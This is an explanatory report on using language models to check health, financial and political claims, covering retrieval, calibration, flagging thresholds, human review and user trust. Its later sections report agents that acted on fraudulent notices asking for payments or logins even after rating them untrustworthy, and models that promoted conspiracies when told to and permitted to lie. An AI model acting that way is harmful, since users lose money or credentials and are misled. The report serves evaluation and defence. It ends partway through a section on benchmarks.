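A model needs documents to check a claim against if its training didn't cover the claim, and a stricter rule for when to answer if it has the relevant facts but answers too readily. Anyone setting up checking for a platform, a bank or a clinic should start with the documents, because they change what information the model can use. The next steps are to test the model's confidence with those documents available, use that confidence to set the threshold for flagging a claim, and decide which cases people should review.

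### Giving the model evidence

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on claims rated by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact between 2007 and 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "true" to "pants on fire", or say that they lacked enough information. Working from memory, the standard models had macro F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3.

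These scores are low partly because the scale has six labels. Random guessing among six equally common labels would score about 0.17, and a model gets no credit for calling a "false" claim "mostly false". The scores are therefore not comparable with those from true-or-false tests, and they could greatly understate how many falsehoods a model can detect.

Step-by-step reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but Google's Gemini models did worse with it. GPT-4o with search cited at least one page in 64% of its answers, while the Gemini models almost never cited any.

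The researchers also built a curated collection by having GPT-3.5 summarise more than 24,000 PolitiFact articles and adding PolitiFact's verdict to each summary. Giving the models the three, six or nine summaries most similar to each claim raised macro F1 by an average of 233%. GPT-4o scored highest, rising from 0.27 without the collection to 0.90, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, gained only 0.26.

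However, the collection contained PolitiFact's own article on every claim in the test. The software ranked that article's summary among the top six for 98% of claims, so the models were nearly always given the official verdict. The 0.90 mostly measures how well GPT-4o can match a claim to an existing fact-check and copy the result. That would be useful to a platform where the same health myths return every winter, but the score doesn't measure much about how well GPT-4o would judge a new scam. GPT-4o with web search had some of the same advantage, since 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the exact claim. To estimate performance on new claims, a tester could remove each claim's own fact-check from the collection and measure how far the score falls.

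Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, tested claims for which there was often no existing fact-check. They had GPT-4o write news stories containing errors, such as the wrong date for a tennis final, and extracted 697 claims, of which 532 were false. GPT-4o judged each claim first without search results and then with up to five from Google. Search cut the share of claims without a verdict from 45% to 16%, but raised the share of wrong verdicts from 4.7% to 13%.

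| | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| False claims called false | 39% | 72% |
| False claims called true | 5% | 13% |
| False claims with no verdict | 56% | 16% |
| True claims called true | 87% | 68% |
| True claims called false | 2% | 15% |
| True claims with no verdict | 11% | 18% |

Search nearly doubled the detection rate, and many operators would accept more false alarms in exchange for that. The second row is more worrying because search also more than doubled how often the model called a false claim true, which is the most dangerous error for a person about to take a remedy or send money. Of the claims that GPT-4o called true, 17% were false without search and 38% with it. The test's high share of false claims inflates both figures, but if half the claims had been false, the figures would still have been about 6% and 16%.

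The researchers traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning, and ten to searches that found nothing. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of the 114 claims for which the search found nothing, perhaps because it treated an empty list as a sign that the claim was false. If most of the claims came from genuine local news, that guess would nearly always label a true claim as false.

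The two studies are easier to reconcile if we consider how much had been published about the claims they tested. Journalists had already investigated every PolitiFact claim, but nobody had written about an invented rave in a Massachusetts park. Health and financial claims include both kinds, from famous vaccine myths to new investment schemes.

For high-stakes claims, searching a chosen collection of sources first is safer. For health claims, the collection could contain current treatment guidelines and drug-safety notices. For financial claims, it could contain company filings, registers of authorised firms and regulators' warning lists. The operator can require the model to quote the passage that settles the claim. If the model gives a verdict without such a passage, software can replace the verdict with "no evidence found".

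A collection of current, relevant documents can still mislead. A firm may be missing from a warning list only because nobody has reported it yet, and a model can mistake that absence for evidence that the firm is safe. This may be why GPT-4o missed more scams after receiving ratings of their links. Testers should therefore record, at each harm level, how often the search returned a document that could settle the claim. If it did so for 95% of celebrity rumours and 40% of investment offers, a better model would not close most of the gap in detection between them.

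### Checking confidence at each harm level

Even with good evidence, a model will sometimes be wrong, and its confidence is useful only if it is lower when it is wrong. In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) compared nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages, using verdicts from 174 fact-checking organisations. They asked simple questions such as "Is this true?" in the claim's own language, and also tried a prompt that told the model to act as a professional fact-checker.

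The researchers measured confidence by how often a model gave a definite verdict. Smaller models gave more verdicts and got more of them wrong.

| Model | Claims given a definite verdict | Definite verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Up to 88% | About 60% |
| GPT-4o | Below 40% | Up to 89% |
| o1-preview | 72% | 84% |

At these rates, Llama 2 7B would give about 35 wrong verdicts per 100 claims, o1-preview about 12 and GPT-4o about four. These counts are approximate because the figures for Llama and GPT-4o may come from different prompts. Even so, the extra errors can make a cheap model a poor choice for high-stakes claims. A platform that screens millions of posts still has a reason to choose the smallest models, which cost less than 10 cents per 1,000 claims, compared with $2.22 for GPT-4o and $88.75 for o1-preview.

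Qazi and colleagues liken the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. The comparison is loose, because a model that answers only 40% of questions and gets 89% of those right may have correctly identified the ones it could not answer rather than underestimated itself. The researchers also counted replies such as "probably false" as no verdict, although a careful fact-checker might give that answer. But the larger models were also more accurate on claims that every model had judged, so their higher accuracy did not come only from answering easier claims.

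Language also affected how cautious the models were. On Portuguese claims, GPT-4 gave a definite verdict 27% of the time and was right in 81% of those cases. Llama 2 7B gave one 82% of the time and was right in 63% of those cases. All nine models are now old, and the study doesn't break down results by harm level, so operators need to compare results across harm levels on the model they intend to use.

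This requires a probability for each claim. The simplest method is to ask the model how likely the claim is to be false, from 0% to 100%. Another is to ask for a verdict 20 times and use the share of "false" answers. The tester then separates the claims by harm level, groups those with similar probabilities, and compares the average probability in each group with the share of claims that were false.

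In the invented example below, a model has given 400 claims a 10% probability of being false.

| | Claims | Actually false |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 200 | 36 (18%) |
| Low-stakes | 200 | 4 (2%) |
| All | 400 | 40 (10%) |

The model appears perfectly calibrated overall, but high-stakes claims are almost twice as likely to be false as it states. An operator who checked only the last row would let too many dangerous claims through. A common summary, expected calibration error, has the same weakness if the tester calculates it only once for all claims:

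ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |stated probability − actual share|

Here n_b is the number of claims in a group and N is the total. The error is zero across all 400 claims but 8 percentage points within each harm level.

The groups with low probabilities need the most claims because they contain the misses. If five of 100 claims in a group turn out to be false, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. With 20 of 400, the range narrows to about 3% to 8%. If the stated probabilities are consistently too high or too low, the tester can fit a correction for each harm level on one set of claims and check it on another.

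A correction that works on the test set can still fail in use if the base rate is different. Suppose a model is well calibrated on a set in which half the messages are scams, and it gives one message a 90% probability of being a scam, or odds of 9 to 1. On a platform where only 1% of messages are scams, the prior odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same message has odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. This calculation assumes that scams and genuine messages look the same in both places, so it is a starting point for checking the model on local data.

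Models' stated confidence can also be much too high on hard questions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The expected calibration error was between 47 and 85 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, and its error was 84 points. Judging a claim is a different task, but an operator should not assume that a model's "95% sure" is as reliable for an obscure drug interaction as for a famous myth.

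### Setting the threshold from the costs

Once the probabilities are reliable, the operator can decide how high the probability of falsehood must be before the system flags a claim. Let p be that probability, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the claim does harm only if it is true, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting it pass does harm only if it is false, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when:

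(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Rearranging this gives the rule:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a false claim is as harmful as flagging a true one, the system should flag claims that are more than 50% likely to be false. If a miss is 19 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 19) = 0.05, so the system should flag a claim with even a 6% chance of being false.

High stakes do not always justify a low threshold for flagging a claim, because a false alarm can be dangerous too. A model could, for example, wrongly tell a patient that a genuine drug recall is a hoax. If a miss does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 50, the threshold is one-third, the same as for a trivial rumour where the harms are 2 and 1. When the claim is true, a warning such as "check this with a pharmacist before you act" does much less damage than "false", so a lower threshold is reasonable for that kind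 of warning.

The threshold must also depend on how rare false claims are. For example, a hypothetical bank screens 10,000 messages, 100 of which are scams, and can choose between two settings.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 98% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 15% |
| Scams caught | 90 | 98 |
| Scams missed | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 495 | 1,485 |
| Precision | 15% | 6% |

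The stricter setting catches eight more scams and raises 990 more false alarms, so it is better only if one miss does more harm than 990 / 8, or about 124, false alarms. If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm, measured in false alarms, is 495 + 10 × 19 = 685 at the looser setting and 1,485 + 2 × 19 = 1,523 at the stricter one. Both are better than no screening, for which the total would be 1,900.

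This agrees with the 5% threshold. The stricter setting flags 998 extra messages, of which only eight (0.8%) are scams. Flagging messages this unlikely to be scams makes sense only when missing a scam is extremely harmful.

More generally, moving to a stricter setting is worthwhile when C_FN / C_FP is greater than:

(increase in false-positive rate × share of genuine messages) / (increase in detection rate × share of scams)

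With a base rate of 10% instead of 1%, this falls from about 124 to about 11. A bank might therefore use the looser setting for all incoming messages and the stricter one for messages that customers have reported as suspicious, since a much larger share of those will be scams.

The harm caused by each type of error is the hardest number to obtain. A bank can estimate the average loss from a scam, but nobody knows exactly how many unnecessary warnings do as much harm as one abandoned cancer treatment. An operator can try several plausible ratios of the harm from a missed false claim to the harm from a false alarm, and see whether the best setting changes. Each false alarm may also do more harm as the number of alarms rises, because customers who receive many mistaken warnings may stop reading them.

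The right threshold also depends on whose losses the operator counts. Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, almost the reverse of the 5% example, according to internal documents described in Reuters investigations republished on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Under the formula, that threshold would be right if banning an honest advertiser caused 19 times as much loss as leaving a fraudulent one in place.

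A ban is severe, so a high threshold is easier to defend for a ban than for a warning. Meta also charged suspected fraudsters more for advertisements if they fell below the ban threshold, which it said was meant to make them less competitive. But the company loses revenue when it bans an advertiser, while users bear most of the loss from a scam. According to one document, the team vetting advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue. Meta said this was not a hard limit and that the documents gave a selective view of its work.

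Regulators can change that balance by making misses more expensive for the platform. In the European Commission's view, Meta has not done enough to curb fraudulent advertising on Instagram and Facebook, and the Commission could fine the company up to 6% of its turnover (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*).

### Applying the threshold outside the model

Wang and colleagues tested whether an operator could skip the arithmetic by stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and declining to answer scored zero. By the same reasoning as before, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 95% for a penalty of 19.

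The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose to 100, even when the researchers told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Scores improved when the researchers made that decision themselves, using each model's stated confidence. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score on the hardest questions, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

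Despite the improvement, all ten models still scored below zero, so declining every question would have been better than relying on any of them. The rule was sound, but the models were too confident for it to reject enough wrong answers. The calibration check therefore has to come before the threshold.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence predicted when each of four models would decline to answer, although it separated right from wrong answers less well than a calibrated measure did. This is compatible with the results above, because a model may decline more often when it is unsure and still use roughly the same cutoff whether an error loses one point or 100. Software can adjust the cutoff instead of the model by comparing the probability with a threshold for each harm level.

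This software chooses a threshold according to the claim's harm level. If a language model assigns that level and underrates a dangerous remedy, the software will apply the more lenient threshold to a claim that needed the stricter one. A simple safeguard is to treat a claim as high-stakes whenever the rating is uncertain or the message asks someone to send money, share a password or change their medicine.

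### When to send a case to a person

With a single threshold, a system can only flag a claim or let it pass. Human review adds a third option, at a cost of R per case. If the reviewer were always right, review would have the lowest expected cost when p is between R / C_FN and 1 − R / C_FP. Below that range, a miss is too unlikely to justify review. Above it, the claim is almost certainly false, and the system can flag it without review.

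The invented costs below show how much the range depends on the stakes.

| Case | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of review | Review when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large payment to a new account | £1,900 | £100 | £10 | 0.5% to 90% |
| Job offer with a small fee | £50 | £25 | £10 | 20% to 60% |
| Celebrity rumour | £5 | £5 | £10 | Never |

For the large payment, review is worthwhile across almost the whole range, but reviewers may not have time for all those cases. If the bank in the earlier example sent staff every message flagged at the stricter setting, they would have 1,583 to read, which would take 132 hours at five minutes each. Staff who can't read everything should start with the cases that have the highest expected loss, rather than those most likely to be false. A 2% chance of losing £50,000 is an expected loss of £1,000, while a 60% chance of losing £20 is an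 expected loss of £12.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose the bank's staff recognise 90% of the scams they receive and mistake 5% of the genuine messages for scams. They would catch about 88 of the 98 scams sent to them and leave about 74 false alarms. Precision would rise from 6% to 54%, but the final detection rate would be slightly lower than the 90% that the looser setting achieved without any staff.

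To do better than the model, reviewers usually need information it did not have. Annotators in the scam test by Topcuoglu and colleagues could not settle 29% of the samples with the information they had. A bank employee who can see the account history, or call the supposed sender on a known number, has a much better chance of settling such cases. A pharmacist or doctor who can ask what else the patient takes should review claims about medicine. Reviewers should also record their own judgement before they see the model's, because the model's can influence it.

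A person should review some cases regardless of the probability the model gives. These include high-stakes claims for which the search found nothing relevant, where Yao, Sun and Xue also recommend human checking, and actions that are hard to undo, such as transferring someone's savings or stopping a prescribed drug. If no reviewer is available, the system should tell the user that it could not verify the claim and direct them to an independent source, such as the phone number on their bank card. A payment can often wait for an answer, but someone with symptoms of a stroke needs emergency care immediately, without waiting for a fact-check.

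### Using graded risk scores

A true-or-false verdict gives reviewers little help in deciding what to read first, and it can miss advice that is dangerous because of what it leaves out. An article might correctly say that extreme fasting causes rapid weight loss but not mention that it can also make people lose consciousness. *Development and validation of a tool for detecting misinformation risk* (Ruani, Reiss and Kalea, 2026) describes Diet-MisRAT, a questionnaire for rating such content about diet and health.

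One tool scores an article's risk by having a person or a language model answer questions about the article's inaccuracy, incompleteness, deceptiveness and potential to harm health. The tool multiplies each answer's weight by the question's risk level, so a hazardous omission can add more to the score than a minor error. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the article in one of five bands, from very low risk (below 21%) to very high (81% or more). A platform could send articles in the highest band to a dietitian immediately and add a note about missing safety information to those in the middle.

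The researchers set a benchmark and compared users' answers with it. The median correlation was 0.92 for 15 experienced nutrition professionals and 0.98 for ten ChatGPT runs. GPT-4o matched the benchmark more closely than o3, which underestimated the risk on a few questions. The professionals took an average of nearly 38 minutes to complete the questionnaire, and o3 took 25 seconds.

Everyone rated the same moderate-risk article, so these results show only that ChatGPT could apply the questionnaire to that article much as the researchers would. They don't show whether the tool would rate a lethal fasting plan as riskier than a harmless exaggeration about blueberries, or whether ChatGPT could use it to distinguish them. Ruani and colleagues say the tool still needs testing on low-risk and high-risk material. It is also meant for medium-length and long articles, so a one-line claim in a chat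 may not contain enough to score.

An operator can't use a Diet-MisRAT score as p in the threshold formula, because a score of 60% does not mean that the article has a 60% chance of being false. The score is more useful for estimating how much harm a miss would cause. Adding up the answers may also hide a single serious danger in an otherwise careful article, such as a dose ten times too high. To prevent this, a platform could send a reviewer any article with the worst possible answer on health harm, whatever its total score.

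*FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) describes another tool, which signals when its own output needs checking. GPT-4o mini scores each text three times on 19 features, including emotional language, faulty logic and signs of deception, and a statistical model uses the scores to place the text in one of six risk bands. A separate "caution index" rises when the three sets of scores differ, when the text may be ironic, or when the statistical model disagrees with the language model's direct judgement of whether the text is misleading.

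FakeSpotter had macro F1 scores of about 0.79 on a test set of 153 texts. Its disagreement signals are a sensible way to choose cases for review, but they won't identify every error, because a model can make the same mistake three times. The tool estimates whether a text could spread as viral misinformation, not how much it could harm its reader. A polite message asking one pensioner to move their savings could get a low score for both risk and caution.

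Operators therefore also need to check what their system lets through. A small random sample is not enough when scams are rare. At the looser setting in the bank example, 9,415 messages pass without a flag and ten of them are scams, so a random sample of 300 would probably contain none. Reviewers will find more if they sample extra messages from just below the threshold and extra messages involving large payments. Reports from victims can reveal other misses if someone acts on them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports.

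## What happens when people and platforms rely on these checks

A correct verdict prevents harm only if someone sees it, believes it and changes their plans. Suppose 100 people are about to act on a false claim that a chatbot would call false 90% of the time. If half of them ask the chatbot, and 40% of those who get a correct verdict change their minds, the chatbot stops 18 people (100 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4). Perfect detection would raise that to 20, while persuading everyone to ask, with detection still at 90%, would raise it to 36. These numbers are invented, but experiments have measured how often people ask for a check and how they respond to the answer.

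### Correct verdicts that did not help readers

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines. Half were true, and half favoured each main party. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. The researchers gave them no fact-checks, human fact-checks, ChatGPT's fact-checks, or a button that revealed ChatGPT's fact-checks. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, gave these verdicts:

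| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| False | 4 | 18 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |

ChatGPT labeled 90% of the false headlines as false, but also 20% of the true ones. Discernment is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. Showing everyone ChatGPT's verdicts changed discernment by −4.5 points (95% CI −10.0 to +0.9), and offering a button to see the verdicts made almost no difference. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

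The human checks worked mainly because they raised belief in true headlines by about 16 points; they hardly changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT could not do the same because it confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, so its high detection rate did not reliably indicate how useful it was. A model that confirmed more true headlines might have helped much more. The researchers told participants when a check came from ChatGPT but did not say who had written the human checks, which could explain part of the difference.

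ChatGPT's correct "false" verdicts did not significantly reduce belief in false headlines, possibly because many participants already doubted them. But belief in the four true headlines it wrongly called false fell by 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points.

The effect of the unsure answers matters for high-stakes claims because it suggests that readers may not treat "I can't tell" as neutral. ChatGPT often expressed uncertainty by saying that a story was possible, which readers could have taken as mild support. Two headlines are too few to establish how people respond to uncertainty in general, but the result is a good reason to test the wording of such answers.

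When participants had the button, about half opened nearly every check and the rest opened only a few. People who opened the checks were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly labeled false. They may have opened checks for headlines they already found believable, so the checks did not necessarily cause this.

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and a false political headline rarely harms its reader directly. The experiment doesn't show how a patient would respond to a model's verdict on a treatment, or how an investor would respond to one on an offer.

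### Friendly chatbots and the choice to verify

A chatbot's conversational style can affect whether people believe a dangerous claim. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 American adults that they were testing a new health assistant, which then gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

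*Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Век, reports that the researchers showed all participants the same scripted exchange, with each false claim on screen for about eight seconds. The more conversational version added greetings and small talk, referred back to earlier details and displayed its answers letter by letter. Participants found this version less cold and mechanical, which was linked to greater trust, but they did not consider it more accurate or objective.

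The researchers also varied whether participants could verify the information. Some had no option to verify, some saw only a cue, some had to click a button to check, and some could choose whether to check. The cue alone hardly affected trust. People who checked found the information much less credible, but only 61 of the 122 who had a choice did so.

The 61 people who chose to check may have been more sceptical from the start, so the group that had to check provides better evidence. The study tested verification only on false information, so it cannot show whether checking makes people trust true advice more or just makes them distrust the assistant. Participants rated credibility and did not have to choose a treatment. The study also did not test harmless falsehoods, so the effect of a friendly style may be larger or smaller when the stakes are low.

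Easy access to other sources does not solve the problem either. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people checked regardless of the question, while others trusted the chatbot by default. Their existing trust in chatbots was a better predictor of whether they checked than the properties of the answers.

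A warm style made participants more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers. Participants who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. This is only a correlation, and those who asked a second chatbot may have been more careful in other ways.

The questions were also low-stakes. One asked which country has the most forest per person, and participants earned £0.10 for each question they answered. People might check more carefully before transferring their savings. Still, Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions. In that experiment, searching the web reduced blind agreement with an AI, but people with the AI were still less accurate than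 people without it.

### Changing beliefs through conversation

A longer conversation can change minds when a short verdict does not. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) describes DebunkBot, which responds to a person's particular beliefs with evidence. Researchers from Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon found that it could reduce belief in conspiracy theories that were still emerging. Such theories can have serious consequences, as in 2020, when the false claim that 5G masts spread the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks on telecommunications equipment.

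DebunkBot is designed to argue against conspiracy theories, so its success is evidence that it can persuade people, not that it can detect false claims. The same persuasive ability can promote falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie.

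The models could substantially raise or lower belief in conspiracies, and they were not consistently better at lowering it. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative. But telling the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief. An ordinary chatbot error may be less persuasive than these arguments, because nobody has told the chatbot to defend the error.

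Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which chatbots made hesitant parents more likely to say they would vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Standard written health materials worked just as well. Written materials may therefore be the better choice for a health service, since its staff can check every sentence before anyone reads it.

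People may also become less able to spot falsehoods on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. Their performance improved by 21% on average while they discussed the items with an AI system, but by the fourth week their unassisted performance on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The sample was small and the task was not specific to health or money, but a tool that improves people's decisions while they use it could still leave them more vulnerable when a scammer phones and they have no time to consult it.

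### Bad advice without a failed verdict

A chatbot can direct someone to a fraudulent shop without checking whether the shop is genuine. Detection fails when a model accepts a false claim or fake website that a user presents, whereas advice fails when it recommends something harmful in answer to another question. A tester can find out whether poor detection caused the bad advice by asking the same model, in a new conversation, whether the website it recommended is genuine. If the model answers no, it could have recognised the problem but did not do so when making the recommendation.

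*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a November 2026 audit of shopping answers by the company Podqi. Podqi asked chatbots questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy a brand and what its regional websites were. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

Podqi counted sites that impersonated real retailers, revived the names of defunct ones or sold imitation goods, so a buyer might lose their card details on one site and receive a poor copy of a shoe from another. The percentages also depend on the mix of questions, since those about small brands and regional websites were more likely to produce risky answers.

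Across the three chatbots, 57% of the answers containing a risky site recommended it, 34% included it without comment, and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of such answers. About 6% of all ChatGPT answers showed a risky site without a warning. The audit did not track purchases, so these figures measure exposure to risk rather than losses.

When people ask chatbots about health, the danger may come from the sources the chatbots cite. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes 540 queries to six chatbots about stem cells and Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy. One question was "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" Of the 5,025 links in the answers, 23.4% led to for-profit businesses selling treatments.

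| Chatbot | Links to for-profit treatment providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

These percentages do not measure false answers, so a low percentage does not guarantee accuracy. A chatbot could say that no stem-cell treatment cures autism and still link to a clinic that claims otherwise. A parent who follows the link will read a sales pitch, and the researchers found that many of the stem-cell businesses made unsupported claims.

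About 17% of the for-profit links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that had little to do with the question. The researchers think these clinics wrote pages about stem cells to appear in more searches. Retrieval can therefore expose a user to marketing even if the model's knowledge of the treatment is sound, unless the operator limits searches to a chosen collection of sources.

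General scores for health advice also don't measure how well models detect false claims. A study described by Penn State rated AI answers to healthcare queries as nearly 76% accurate. An inaccurate answer might include a false claim, misdiagnose a symptom or omit a warning, and the user may not have asked about a false claim.

### Testing chatbots on false stories

When Full Fact tested chatbots on false stories in August 2026, the chatbots gave misinformation about AI-generated images, wars and royal fall-outs. The errors affected low-stakes gossip as well as subjects where a false belief could put someone in danger.

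An earlier Full Fact investigation found similar problems in the AI summaries that Google Lens, an image-search tool, shows with its results. *Fact check* in The Northern Times reports that the summaries gave false or misleading information about images from misleading videos. The videos supposedly showed events such as the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, the 2025 Air India crash and small boats arriving in Britain. A summary can appear to confirm a false story even when the person searching isn't asking for a fact-check.

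Results were better in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse.

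The good results conflict with earlier NewsGuard audits. The Decoder reports that in August 2025, Perplexity repeated false claims in 47% of cases and ChatGPT in 40%, compared with 17% for Gemini and 10% for Claude. A year earlier, Perplexity had debunked every claim it was tested on. The models and the false stories both changed between audits, so the difference between 2025 and 2026 does not prove that models improved in general.

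The NPR and Full Fact results may both be right. Known propaganda often has published rebuttals that a chatbot can find, while a newly faked image may have none. Identifying an image is also a different task from rebutting a stated claim.

A wrong verdict can spread further when a platform displays it publicly. In August 2024, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gave false information about the deadline for putting presidential candidates on the ballot in nine American states, according to DW. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports that people who asked a chatbot to verify stories about the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 received more falsehoods. Platforms were cutting their human fact-checkers at the time, leaving fewer people to correct such mistakes.

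### Agents that act on notices they distrust

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it, for example, send messages or make payments, so it can cause harm directly by acting on a false claim. *Beyond Belief* tested whether models would act on false notices even after rating them as untrustworthy.

The researchers created 196 false notices, each paired with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 asked for payments or login details and 117 gave wrong information about schedules, places or procedures. Five models rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received simulated tools and a user's request to act on the notice. The researchers counted an action as harmful if the model issued a complete command containing the false notice's harmful content.

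The table shows the percentage of requests on which each model acted. Ratings of 1 to 3 count as untrustworthy.

| Model | All false notices | False notices it rated untrustworthy | False notices, with no rating step | Genuine notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 63 | 98 | 96 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83 | 73 | 91 | 99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 67 | 97 | 99 |
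| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29 | 27 | 48 | 89 |

The models acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. A test that recorded only the ratings would have counted those notices as successful detections.

Gemini refused every false request for a payment or login details, but it acted on 48% of the other false notices, which were about schedules, places and procedures, even though it rated their credibility at only 1.7 on average. The other models acted on 93% to 99% of those notices. The published totals imply that Llama acted on about 38% to 49% of the false requests for payments or login details.

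High stakes could explain this difference, but so could familiarity, since the payment and login requests resembled well-known scams. A changed meeting place looks ordinary, and the model had no way to check it. Qwen acted on nearly all notices of both kinds, so not every model was more careful with money and passwords.

Asking the models for a rating made them more careful. Without that step, harmful actions rose by an average of 15 points across the five models. The increase was 27 points for payment and login requests and 7 for the rest. An agent that handles email will not usually rate each message, so tests with a rating step may make it look safer than it is.

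The user's instruction affected how often agents took harmful actions more than signs of a scam did. Adding such signs to the notices lowered their average credibility rating by about one point on the seven-point scale, but reduced the rate of harmful actions by only 5 percentage points. When users forwarded a notice and asked the agent to handle it appropriately, instead of requesting a specific action, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. Completion of genuine tasks fell by a similar proportion, so the agents had become less active in general.

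Warning Gemini that some information might be false cut its harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut its completion of genuine tasks from 89% to 48%. If 1% of 10,000 notices were false, the warning would prevent 22 harmful actions and block about 4,060 genuine tasks. It would be worthwhile only if one harmful action did more harm than about 185 uncompleted tasks.

Extra training to refuse false notices worked better for Llama than for the smaller Gemma model. With the rating step, Llama's harmful actions on real scams and false claims fell from 78% to 27%, and it still completed 97% of genuine tasks. Gemma's harmful actions fell from 87% to 16%, but it completed only 84% of genuine tasks. Without the rating step, the trained Llama still acted on 71% of the attacks and the trained Gemma on 44%.

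The actions were simulated, and four of the five models are fairly small open ones, so the rates may not apply to the strongest agents. The scoring also did not separate silent actions from those that came with a warning. A user who is warned may be able to cancel a calendar entry, but a warning sent with a completed bank transfer may come too late. A person should therefore approve the transfer first.

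### Why fact-checkers can fall behind

AI can write a false article much more cheaply than another AI system can check it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, studied 5,880 articles from seven models on health, finance, politics, public safety, identity groups and the environment. They rated each usable article on five scales, including harm and the cost of verification. These are the ends of those two scales:

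| Score | Harm if people believe the article | Effort needed to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No plausible route to harm | Someone could debunk it within a minute |
| 5 | Severe, large-scale or irreversible harm | Several claims need an expert, and some may be impossible to verify |

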